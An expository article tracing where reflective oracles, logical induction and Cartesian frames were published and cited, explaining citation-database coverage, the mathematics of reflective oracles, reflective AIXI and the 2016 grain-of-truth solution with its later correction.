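# Where reflective oracles, logical induction and Cartesian frames were published, and who cited them

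## What the three formalisms are for, and how publications and citations are recorded

Reflective oracles, logical induction and Cartesian frames are mathematical formalisms for describing agents, meaning anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions. Researchers at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced them in 2015, 2016 and 2020–21 respectively. Much of the work appeared on web forums and in the institute's own reports as well as at conferences, which is unusual for mathematics and makes it hard to tell how far the ideas have spread beyond the people who started them.

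### The problem they share

Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside the world it reasons about. The world returns a result for each action, and the agent picks the action with the best expected result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her own choices are among the facts about it.

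The model that Demski and Garrabrant use for Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. AIXI is itself uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation. Since every candidate world is a program, none can contain AIXI or a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor called this "a pretty fundamental flaw" in slides for their 2015 conference talk, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins from the same complaint, describing AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy nothing in the environment can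 overwrite.

The assumption of unlimited computation causes a separate difficulty. A consistent probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so a reasoner who follows the rules of probability exactly and knows the definition of π must already be certain of its quadrillionth decimal digit. Theorists call this property logical omniscience. No program could have it because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Starting from a computable guess and updating it as proofs come in also fails, because the reasoner's beliefs then swing back and forth instead of settling.

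Another problem is the line between agent and world. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows itself well enough to be sure that it will take the $10. To compare the options, it must work out what would follow from taking the $5, which it gives probability zero. The usual formula, P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), then gives 0/0. The puzzle looks silly from outside, but describing it from there already divides the world into an agent and an environment that the agent fits into, and Emmy doesn't start with that division.

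Reflective oracles let an agent reason about a world that contains agents as powerful as itself. Logical induction gives a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted, so the reasoner need not be logically omniscient. Cartesian frames list an agent's options as the rows of a table and its environment's options as the columns, which lets a theorist compare different ways of dividing agent from environment.

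These parts do not together form a theory of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant write that reflective oracles give a very general solution to the problem of agents that model one another, but that such agents still need unlimited processing power and so remain logically omniscient. They call logical induction "an early attempt". Their text does not cover Cartesian frames, which came later.

Demski and Garrabrant say the theorist's model of an agent is meant to explain something that will also matter for the systems people run, not to be run itself. That is a fair answer, as far as it goes, to the objection that an agent nobody could run is no use to people who build software. But a definition spreads mostly when other theorists pick it up, while a working method can gain users who never read the paper, so citations matter more here than they would for a piece of software.

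### MIRI and its agent foundations programme

MIRI's interest in these puzzles comes from AI safety. Its researchers wanted a formal account of good reasoning and good decisions, because they thought nobody could check a design against a standard that hadn't been written down. Soares and Fallenstein set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Under "highly reliable agent designs" they listed realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Reflective oracles are relevant to realistic world-models, and logical induction to logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency*, published as a series of illustrated web posts in 2018 and as a preprint in 2019, summarises the programme for general readers.

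This work is no longer based at MIRI. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Affiliation alone therefore cannot separate insiders from outsiders among citing papers, because some insiders have a different affiliation, or none, after mid-2024.

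### Kinds of publication

The reading list on MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page is a fair sample of this literature. It includes posts from Less Wrong and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, MIRI blog posts, numbered MIRI technical reports and preprints. None of these has to pass outside peer review before it appears.

Authors decide when to publish a forum post, and can still revise it after readers criticize it in the comments. A technical report has an institution's name and a serial number on it, and any checking usually happens in-house. A preprint sits on a public server, most often arXiv, whose moderators screen submissions for subject and basic scholarly form but do not judge whether the results are correct.

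Workshop committees read submissions, though often lightly, and some workshops publish nothing permanent. Short conference papers are refereed but have little room for proofs. One of the 2015 papers on reflective oracles fills five pages of a conference volume. For the original proof that such oracles exist, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) cites an appendix to the MIRI technical report, which is a separate document from the refereed paper.

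For a full conference paper in computer science, several reviewers read the submission over a few weeks, a programme committee accepts or rejects it, and a publisher puts the accepted papers into a permanent volume. A journal editor sends an article to referees, who can demand several rounds of revision over months or years. Mathematics journals expect referees to work through the proofs, which conference reviewers may not have time to do.

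Computer scientists generally treat a conference paper as the archival publication. The field moves quickly, its leading conferences reject most submissions, and a later journal version normally has to add new material. In mathematics and philosophy, conferences are mainly for giving talks. Organisers invite speakers or choose them from abstracts, and colleagues consider a result published once a journal accepts it. So a logician who finds only a conference paper for one of these formalisms may conclude that nobody refereed it properly, while a computer scientist would see nothing odd.

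The computer science bibliography dblp follows the field's custom. Its author page for Jessica Taylor, one of the people who developed reflective oracles, lists "Conference and Workshop Papers" separately from "Informal and Other Publications", which include preprints. The first list includes both a workshop paper and a full conference paper from 2016, so the heading alone does not show how strictly a paper was refereed.

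### How databases find citations, and why their totals differ

A database records a citation by matching an entry in the citing paper's reference list to a record of the cited work. Databases differ in where they get these lists and which publications they cover. Google Scholar crawls the web for more or less anything that looks academic, including theses and reports. The subscription databases Scopus and Web of Science cover a pre-selected set of publications. OpenCitations uses the lists that publishers deposit with Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly documents. Semantic Scholar began with computer science and engineering and later added data from Microsoft Academic, a rival to Google Scholar that has since closed.

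Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*. In May and June 2019 they collected citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006 in six databases and matched the lists, which left about 3.07 million citations. The table gives the share of the combined total found in each database, for the two subject areas nearest to the three formalisms.

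| Database | Engineering and computer science | Physics and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 88% | 90% |
| Microsoft Academic | 63% | 57% |
| Scopus | 61% | 64% |
| Dimensions | 54% | 59% |
| Web of Science | 48% | 59% |
| COCI (OpenCitations) | 30% | 36% |

Across all subjects, 26% of the citations were found only in Google Scholar. COCI came last partly because some large publishers, including Elsevier and IEEE, had not opened their reference lists. That gap has probably narrowed. *Assessing and Comparing the Coverage of Italian Publications in OpenCitations* (2026) reports that the University of Bologna's publications average 31.35 citations per item in OpenCitations and 34.71 in Web of Science. The 2019 sample consisted of famous papers, so its percentages may not hold for a paper with a few dozen citations, where one missed thesis has a larger effect.

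OpenAlex, a free database launched in 2022 with data from Microsoft Academic and Crossref, has incomplete reference data. In *OpenAlex*, Borrego and Urbano (2025) found that 64% of the database's records, some 173.5 million, had no references. The database also omits references to documents it does not index. One article they checked by hand cited nine works, but its record listed only five, omitting three items from the US Department of Education and a book, all of which OpenAlex did index. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found that 45% of the OpenAlex records for these publications had any reference data, against 89% in Scopus and 95% in Web of Science. Such a system is likely to have poor coverage of a literature that relies on technical reports and web pages.

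Citation counts also depend on how a database handles versions of a paper. Google Scholar merges a preprint with the later paper and combines their citations. dblp lists the two separately, so the grain-of-truth paper by Leike and colleagues appears twice on Taylor's page. Keeping versions apart splits their citations between two records, and listing the same citing paper twice inflates the total. Some recorded citations are also false. Borrego and Urbano describe a study of three journals from one publisher, which found that at least 9% of the references deposited with Crossref did not appear in the articles.

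Filtering citations by venue also gives unreliable counts. *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (2024) reports that Semantic Scholar has a publication type for under half of its items and a document type for 37%, so a search there limited to citations from journals would leave out many of them without warning.

Citation databases miss most links between forum posts. A post usually has no DOI, its author links to other posts in the text instead of listing references at the end, and no publisher deposits anything with Crossref. Google Scholar indexes some posts. In a discussion titled *What are the requirements for being citable*, one author had found a post of their own there, with no citations listed, and guessed that Google Scholar had included it because of its formatting. On a neighbouring forum, a commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some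 EA Forum posts* could not work out whether Google Scholar covered every post or filtered them. A commenter on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* describes adding special tags for Google Scholar to a personal website and merging stray citations by hand. Few forum authors will do this, so an idea that spread through dozens of linked posts can have almost no citations in the databases.

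In a copy from February 2026, the online bibliography researchr has "No citations of this publication recorded" for *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, which Fallenstein and colleagues presented at the conference AGI 2015. This is wrong, because Leike and colleagues cite the paper in their 2016 article and name it as one of two sources for their central idea. The entry also lists no references, although the printed version ends with nine. Most likely the site holds the title, authors and page numbers but never took in any reference lists, so it would show zero however often a paper was cited.

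### Use, mention and self-citation

Even in a correct total, every citation counts the same. A citing paper *uses* a work if it adopts its definitions, proofs or results, and *mentions* it if it only names it. A *self-citation* is a citation from a paper that shares at least one author with the cited work.

Suppose that two authors, Ortiz and Lund, publish a definition of a "patient reasoner" (the names and the definition are invented). Three later papers contain these sentences:

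- "We adopt Ortiz and Lund's definition of a patient reasoner and prove that every patient reasoner is well calibrated." The authors are strangers to Ortiz and Lund. This is a use.
- "Formal models of limited reasoners include those of Ortiz and Lund and several others." Strangers wrote this one too, and it is a mention. Delete the sentence and the rest of the paper stands.
- "We apply Ortiz and Lund's algorithm to two-player games." Lund is a co-author. This is a use and a self-citation at once.

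A database would report three citations, but only the first sentence is evidence that somebody outside the original pair found the definition worth building on. The third still matters because it shows the idea being used in further work. The article by Leike and colleagues is an example of this third kind, since it builds on reflective oracles and two of its three authors, Taylor and Fallenstein, had helped to invent them.

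Real citations are often harder to classify. Demski and Garrabrant spend several paragraphs explaining reflective oracles but prove nothing with them, so under the definition above the passage counts as a mention. It is not a self-citation, because neither of them wrote the papers on reflective oracles. Their passage on logical induction is a self-citation, because Garrabrant is the first author of that work. Both passages come from the institute that produced both formalisms, but a count based only on authors' names would record the one on reflective oracles as outside interest.

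## Reflective oracles and where they appeared in 2015

In the game of matching pennies, two players, Ann and Bob, each choose heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs, and each can work out what the other will do. Ann's program copies Bob's choice, and Bob's does the opposite of Ann's. No pair of choices fits both programs, because the choices would have to both match and differ.

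Logicians call the underlying trick *diagonalization*, and it doesn't need two players. An *oracle* is a device that correctly answers questions no ordinary program can settle. Suppose an oracle could tell what any program will output, even a program that consults the oracle. Someone could then write a program that asks the oracle what the program itself will output and outputs something else. The program can ask this because a standard theorem lets any program obtain its own source code. Whatever the oracle answered would be wrong, so no such oracle exists.

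The usual solution is to let the oracle answer questions only about programs that cannot consult it. A halting oracle, which reports whether an ordinary program ever finishes, works this way. But a reasoner with the oracle can't appear in any of the worlds it reasons about. In their AGI 2015 slides, Fallenstein and colleagues discussed another attempted solution, an oracle that may give any answer about programs that never finish. That fails too, because the contrary program always finishes: it calls the oracle once and reverses the answer.

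Benya_Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Topological truth predicates* that the problem isn't unique to AIXI. (The username belongs to Benja Fallenstein, the lead author of the 2015 papers.) A perfect Bayesian reasoner may be unsure which possible world it lives in, but the theory assumes it knows everything that happens in each one, since otherwise it couldn't calculate expected utility. If it lives inside one of those worlds, it would have to know its own choice before making it. Fallenstein took a solution from game theory, where players of matching pennies avoid this kind of circularity by flipping coins.

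### The definition

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and can consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle counts as reflective if its answers obey these rules for every M and every p:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
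- If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.
- Otherwise the oracle may answer 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities at all.

If a program is certain to output 0 or 1, it outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p exactly when it outputs 1 with probability below p. The oracle can then give either answer only when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly p. If the program might run forever, the oracle can give either answer for a wider range of p. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.5 and 0 for any p above 0.8, but can give either answer in between.

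A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r, because it outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers 0.

- If 1 − r were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then r would be 1 and the program would never output 1, which is a contradiction.
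- If 1 − r were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then r would be 0 and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly 0.5, the oracle may randomize, and answering 1 half the time makes everything consistent.

The rules allow the oracle to randomize but don't require it to, yet only one probability works for this program. In other cases that probability need not be 0.5. If a program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.3 and does the opposite of the answer, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

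### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle can easily satisfy one contrary program, but it has to be consistent about infinitely many programs at once, many of which query the oracle about one another. It isn't obvious that this is possible. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) proved that it is, using a fixed-point theorem. The proof for the simpler oracle defined above follows the same plan.

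It starts from a guess. For every program M, write down a number eval(M), the guessed probability that M outputs 1. For every question (M, p), write down a number query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. All of these numbers lie between 0 and 1, and mathematicians can treat the whole infinite list as a single point in a large space. A rule then revises the guess:

- Set query(M, p) to 1 if eval(M) is above p and to 0 if eval(M) is below p. If they are equal, any value from 0 to 1 will do.
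- Set eval(M) by looking one step ahead in M's run. If M halts, use its output. If M flips a coin, average the eval numbers of the two programs it might turn into.
- If M's next step is to consult the oracle, weight the possible continuations by the oracle's behaviour: (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q is the query number for M's question and N and N′ are what M becomes after the answers 0 and 1.

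A *fixed point* is a guess that this rule can leave unchanged. At a fixed point, the oracle's answers and the programs' probabilities agree with each other. Induction on the number of steps then shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that M outputs 0, so the oracle obeys the definition even for programs that may not halt.

It remains to show that a fixed point exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem requires a continuous rule, but here the oracle's answer jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) rises past p. Kakutani's theorem can handle the jump because it allows a rule to permit a set of results instead of a single one. The set must never be empty, it must contain everything between any two of its members, and limits of permitted revisions must themselves be permitted. When eval(M) equals p, the rule permits every value from 0 to 1, which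 fills the gap. The theorem therefore applies because the oracle can randomize, which also keeps the contrary program from producing a contradiction.

The theorem gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, and it doesn't say there is only one.

### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

Classical game theory treats players as special and begins with a complete list of them. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, wanted players to be ordinary parts of the environment, no more "fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". Their agents follow causal decision theory, choosing the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. Each agent models its environment as a program with access to the oracle, and that program may contain other agents.

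Such an agent can choose between actions 1 and 0, with payoffs between 0 and 1, by using a program that flips a fair coin. On heads, the program runs the environment with action 1 and outputs 1 with probability equal to the payoff. On tails, it runs the environment with action 0 and outputs 1 with probability equal to one minus the payoff. It therefore outputs 1 with probability ½(u₁ + 1 − u₀), where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about the program with p = ½ and takes the action that the oracle outputs.

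In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let a and b be the probabilities that Ann and Bob play heads. Ann's payoff is b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so her comparison program outputs 1 with probability b. Bob's payoff is 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so his program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above ½, the oracle would make Ann always play heads and therefore Bob always play tails, so b would be 0. If b were below ½, Ann would always play tails and Bob would always play heads, so b would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so b = ½, and the same reasoning gives a = ½.

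The randomness in the agents' play comes from the oracle, which answers randomly because it faces a tie. It has to draw fresh randomness for each call, since otherwise Bob could repeat Ann's question, learn the answer she got and beat her every time.

The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The argument covers other games because the oracle always picks the better action and randomizes only between equally good ones. If Ann and Bob both want to match, there are three equilibria, each consistent with some reflective oracle: both play heads, both play tails, or both randomize evenly. When a reader asked who chooses between equilibria, Benya_Fallenstein answered that the choice "gets outsourced to the oracle". The same reader asked about the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the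 other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Fallenstein confirmed that these agents defect, and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature."

An equilibrium of a game can also give a reflective oracle. Take a finite list of questions about programs that always finish and never make the same oracle call twice, and turn each question (M, p) into a player with two actions. Action 0 has payoff p, and action 1 has a payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1 when the players' actions serve as the oracle's answers. The player prefers action 1 exactly when M outputs 1 with probability above p, so an equilibrium of this ordinary finite game is a reflective oracle for those questions.

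The construction fails when a program asks about itself, because the player would then supply the answer that determines its own payoff. The solution is to add another player who copies the first player's probability and supplies the answer instead. A lemma in the long preprint on reflective oracles makes this copying possible by showing that, in a three-player variant of matching pennies, one player's probability must equal another's at every equilibrium.

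### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, the predictor on which Hutter built AIXI, has the same limitation. It predicts the next bit of a sequence using every program that might be producing the sequence, weighted as in AIXI. Some of these programs never produce their next bit, so the predictor needs a halting oracle, and a machine with a halting oracle is not among the programs it uses. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that giving the hypotheses a stronger deterministic oracle doesn't solve this, because the predictor then needs an even stronger one.

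Fallenstein and colleagues closed the gap in the AGI paper. In their version, a hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far, x, and outputs the next one, so a question to the oracle now includes x as well as M and p.

They first replaced every program M with a program N that always finishes. N flips a coin, and on heads it returns the oracle's answer about M at p = 0.5. On tails it moves p to 0.75 if the answer was 1 and to 0.25 if it was 0, then repeats the process. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.6, the oracle's successive answers are the binary digits of 0.6, which begin 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. N returns these answers with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so it returns 1 with probability 0.6.

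The predictor then picks a program N at random, with shorter programs more likely. It works out the probability that N would have produced the bits seen so far, keeps N with that probability, and otherwise starts again. Once it keeps a program, it outputs that program's next bit. This procedure, called rejection sampling, gives the same probabilities as Bayes's rule. The predictor is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses.

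Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the predictor's probabilities converge to the right ones in any environment that such a program can generate. One of those environments outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, which would make an ordinary predictor fail. With a reflective oracle, the next bit is 1 with probability one half, and the predictor's probability converges to that value.

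Reflective AIXI is an agent built the same way, whose hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem examined that condition. According to the slides, the real world also contains no reflective oracles, and real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

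### The record, from forum to proceedings

Benya_Fallenstein posted the first version of reflective oracles on 15 November 2014, on a forum whose posts now appear on the AI Alignment Forum. That version is about sentences of set theory and contains no programs, and its proof assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which goes beyond the usual axioms. Christiano commented that few people would be able to follow it in that form. He described a version with Turing machines that he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. Fallenstein adopted the suggestion, and the Turing machine version was the one later published.

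Fallenstein's early machine version gave useful answers only about programs that halt regardless of the oracle's answers, which made a Solomonoff-style predictor awkward to define. The multibit post of 25 January 2015 dropped this restriction. Its oracle takes a program, a string of bits and a fraction, and compares the fraction with the probability that the program's output starts with that string. If a program stops producing output, the oracle treats the output as continuing with bits drawn from some fixed distribution. A predictor can then pick a program at random, run it, and ask the oracle about the result. The post reverses the papers' convention for the oracle's answers, so a 1 means that the fraction is above the probability.

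In *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, Fallenstein explained why the group no longer needed the multibit version. While writing up the details, they had noticed that a hypothesis could read the earlier bits as input and output only the next one, so a single-bit oracle was enough. On 22 March, Taylor, posting as jessicata (2015), summarised the work in *Forum Digest* and listed two papers alongside the posts.

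Years after the multibit post, Cole Wyeth, who has since worked on reflective oracles, asked whether one step of its proof needed an extra property of the space, and noted that the space has it. A later comment under the single-bit post made the more substantial point that the rejection sampling in the AGI paper works only with weights that a program can compute to any desired accuracy. This excludes the usual weights in Solomonoff induction, which depend on the length of the shortest description of a program, though the construction in the 2016 paper can handle them.

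| Date | Version | Outside checking | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 to March 2015 | Forum posts | Readers' comments | The set-theoretic version, the multibit oracle and abandoned definitions |
| 28 April 2015 | Two MIRI technical reports | None required | The game theory and AIXI results as formal papers |
| 22–25 July 2015 | AGI conference paper, 10 pages | Conference reviewers | Reflective Solomonoff induction and AIXI in a permanent volume |
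| August 2015 | Preprint on arXiv | None on correctness | Full proofs for the game theory paper on a public server |
| 28–31 October 2015 | LORI workshop paper, 5 pages | Workshop reviewers | A short account in a logic volume |

MIRI released "Reflective oracles: A foundation for classical game theory" and the AIXI paper together. A month later, in *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015), it announced that the AIXI paper would appear in the conference proceedings. Springer published it as pages 60–69 of the volume for the Berlin meeting. The printed abstract differs from the April one only in calling the machine T instead of M, so refereeing seems to have changed little, at least in the abstract. AGI is a specialised conference on artificial general intelligence, and its audience was likely to know Hutter's theory already, which the paper repairs.

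*Reflective Oracles*, a game theory paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), appeared on pages 411–415 of the Springer proceedings of LORI, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction held in Taipei. LORI's participants include philosophers and logicians who study games and knowledge, and they would recognise a diagonal argument at once. But five pages, including references, are hardly enough for the definition, the link to Nash equilibrium and a complete fixed-point argument.

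The long preprint is the best version for checking the mathematics. Its main text treats programs that are certain to halt. One appendix proves the copying lemma for the three-player game, and another proves that reflective oracles exist, including for programs that may not halt. The preprint has the same title and abstract as the April report and is free to read, while Springer charges for the conference chapters. The LORI paper replaced "classical game theory" in the title with "game theory in artificial intelligence", so a database that matches works by title may create two records for one result.

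The preprint's nineteen references include the LORI paper, listed as forthcoming, but not the AGI paper. Its conclusion sketches a reflective Solomonoff induction and leaves the details to future work, although the AGI paper had given them in July. The LORI paper, presented in Taipei, cites the preprint, but neither mentions that this predictor already existed.

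## The grain of truth problem and later uses of reflective oracles

The agents in the 2015 game theory paper knew exactly which programs the other players were running. Players usually have to learn that by watching one another. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under one condition, players who begin with only beliefs about one another's strategies will end up in equilibrium.

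### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be following. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule after each round and plays whatever maximizes its expected total payoff, counting later rounds for less. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others really follow. If every player's prior has one, play almost surely comes to look like an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

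To see why, suppose Ann starts by giving Bob's true strategy a probability of 1/1000. She then gives any sequence of his moves at least a thousandth of the probability that the true strategy gives it. Over the whole infinite game, her predictions can therefore do worse than those of an observer who knew Bob's strategy by a factor of at most 1,000, or about 10 bits. Because this total loss is bounded over infinitely many rounds, the loss per round must shrink in the later ones. Ann's predictions of Bob's next move approach the truth, and since she plays her best response to those predictions, she ends up close to her best response to Bob.

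According to *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015), learners who care only about the current round converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game, but very patient learners may not, because a repeated game has other equilibria.

### Why a large enough class is hard to find

Bob is also playing a best response to his own beliefs, so Ann's prior has to cover strategies that are best responses to priors like hers. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a class of strategies that is big enough to be interesting and includes best responses to beliefs about its own members.

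Small classes with this property are easy to find. Leike and colleagues give one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy that starts defecting only if the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes the opponent is using one of these strategies should cooperate until a defection looks imminent and then defect, which is also a strategy in the class. The class loses the property if it also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who might be facing tit for tat may do better by defecting and then trying to restore cooperation, and no strategy in the class does that.

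The class of all computable strategies is much larger, but a best response to beliefs about all of them has to average over every program, including those that never finish. No program can do that, so the best response falls outside the class, and adding it produces a bigger class with the same problem. The class of all strategies contains its own best responses, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies. The economist John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved theorems that seemed to rule out any satisfactory class.

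### How the 2016 construction works

Leike, then at the Australian National University, and Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI presented their joint solution at UAI, a refereed conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. From Ann's point of view, Bob and the rules of the game form a single environment that receives her moves and returns her observations and rewards. The solution constructs a class of such environments.

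1. Fix one reflective oracle, and list every program that can flip coins, read the history of play and consult that oracle.
2. Fill in the gaps left by programs that may never answer. Ask the oracle about each program at closer and closer thresholds, to find where its answers switch from 1 to 0. If they switch at 0.6, count the program as outputting 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. (If the oracle's random answers make the search end in different places, use the average.)
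3. Give each completed program a prior weight and combine them into one Bayesian predictor. A program with the oracle can approximate this predictor from below, so the predictor is on the list too, once step 2 has filled in its own gaps.
4. Choose each action as the 2015 agents do, by asking the oracle which of two actions is worth more. The values now take in all future rewards.

Step 3 fails for ordinary programs. Step 4 handles ties, since no finite calculation can confirm that two values are exactly equal. Fallenstein and colleagues had stated the result behind step 4 in their AGI paper without proving it. Together, the steps yield an agent that best-responds to its beliefs about the class and is itself a program with the oracle. An environment that contains such an agent is therefore in the class, and other agents of the same kind give it positive probability.

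Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can make successive guesses at its answers that eventually settle on the right ones, although its output never shows when they have settled. At stage k, the program assigns answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), runs the programs in those questions for k steps, and checks that nothing contradicts the answers. It then refines them, and if no refinement passes the check, it backs up and tries other answers. The 2015 theorem guarantees that some path through this search goes on forever, and each stage offers finitely many options, so the program backs up to any given stage only finitely often. A corollary is that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, because its ability to randomize removes too much information.

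Limit computability doesn't guarantee a correct answer by any given time. A forum post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, sketches an oracle that programs could compute because it answers only about programs that finish within a time limit. According to the post, letting each question set its own limit fails because writing down a large number takes far less time than counting up to it. A program can therefore ask about itself with an exponentially longer limit at every call, until the chain of calls has simulated a computation of any length. The post instead fixes a limit at the start that bounds the running time and question length for every later call. This leaves only finitely many questions, and an ordinary equilibrium supplies consistent answers.

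Even so, the limited oracle would be powerful. A chain of quick programs could carry out a long computation by passing along intermediate results, as long as those results stay short. The author called the work "super-preliminary", said it took about two hours, and expected it to lead to a reflective version of AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited form of AIXI. The post does not construct one. Readers found the proof about passing results along unclear and the existence proof not yet rigorous, though one expected the existence proof to go through.

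### What the theorem does and does not guarantee

Leike and colleagues proved that if the players know the game and one another's strategies, any computable game has mutually optimal strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium even in situations that never arise in play.

Players who also have to learn the game may never reach equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give the example of two Bayesian agents playing repeated matching pennies. The first agent, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could do better, but each one's prior makes it very probable that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. Each prior includes the truth but gives it too little weight to make the risk worth taking,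 so neither agent ever experiments.

Leike and colleagues therefore switched to *Thompson sampling*. An agent using this method draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The random draws make it explore. In any computable game, if all the agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of its best response tends to 1 for any ε above zero. The agents don't need to know in advance what the game is or that it has other players. They may still be badly wrong about situations they never encounter. They are also no longer the expected-utility maximizers that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes, since they sometimes act on a hypothesis they think unlikely.

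The conference paper constructs the class but refers readers to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for the proofs of the multi-agent results. The thesis restates the solution in its seventh chapter, and readers need it to check convergence.

### The authors correct the paper

As of April 2024, Taylor's dblp page listed nothing on reflective oracles after 2016. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2024) followed up with *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, in which Leike and Taylor revised their own earlier work. The title page is dated September 2024, but the preprint went online in 2025.

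The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to the new class if the players knew the game and knew the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues write that the paper neither correctly formulated this solution nor proved it in full. It constructed a class of environments, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns beliefs about strategies, and it focused mostly on Thompson sampling.

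The new paper builds the class of strategies explicitly and constructs a strategy in it, ζ, which assigns every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member assigns it. Each player uses ζ as its belief about each opponent. The best response to ζ is also in the class, so ζ contains a grain of truth about players who best-respond to it, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

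In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up playing close to fifty-fifty. A Bayesian who maximizes expected payoff never has to randomize, but the deterministic best responses here may lie outside the class, and the players use the oracle to break ties.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain how the class avoids the impossibility theorems. Nachbar showed that no class can meet all of four conditions in a broad range of repeated games:

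- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- Every randomizing strategy has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response available.

The oracle class fails the condition about deterministic counterparts because it includes a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what program number t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore takes, in some round, an action that this strategy never takes in that round.

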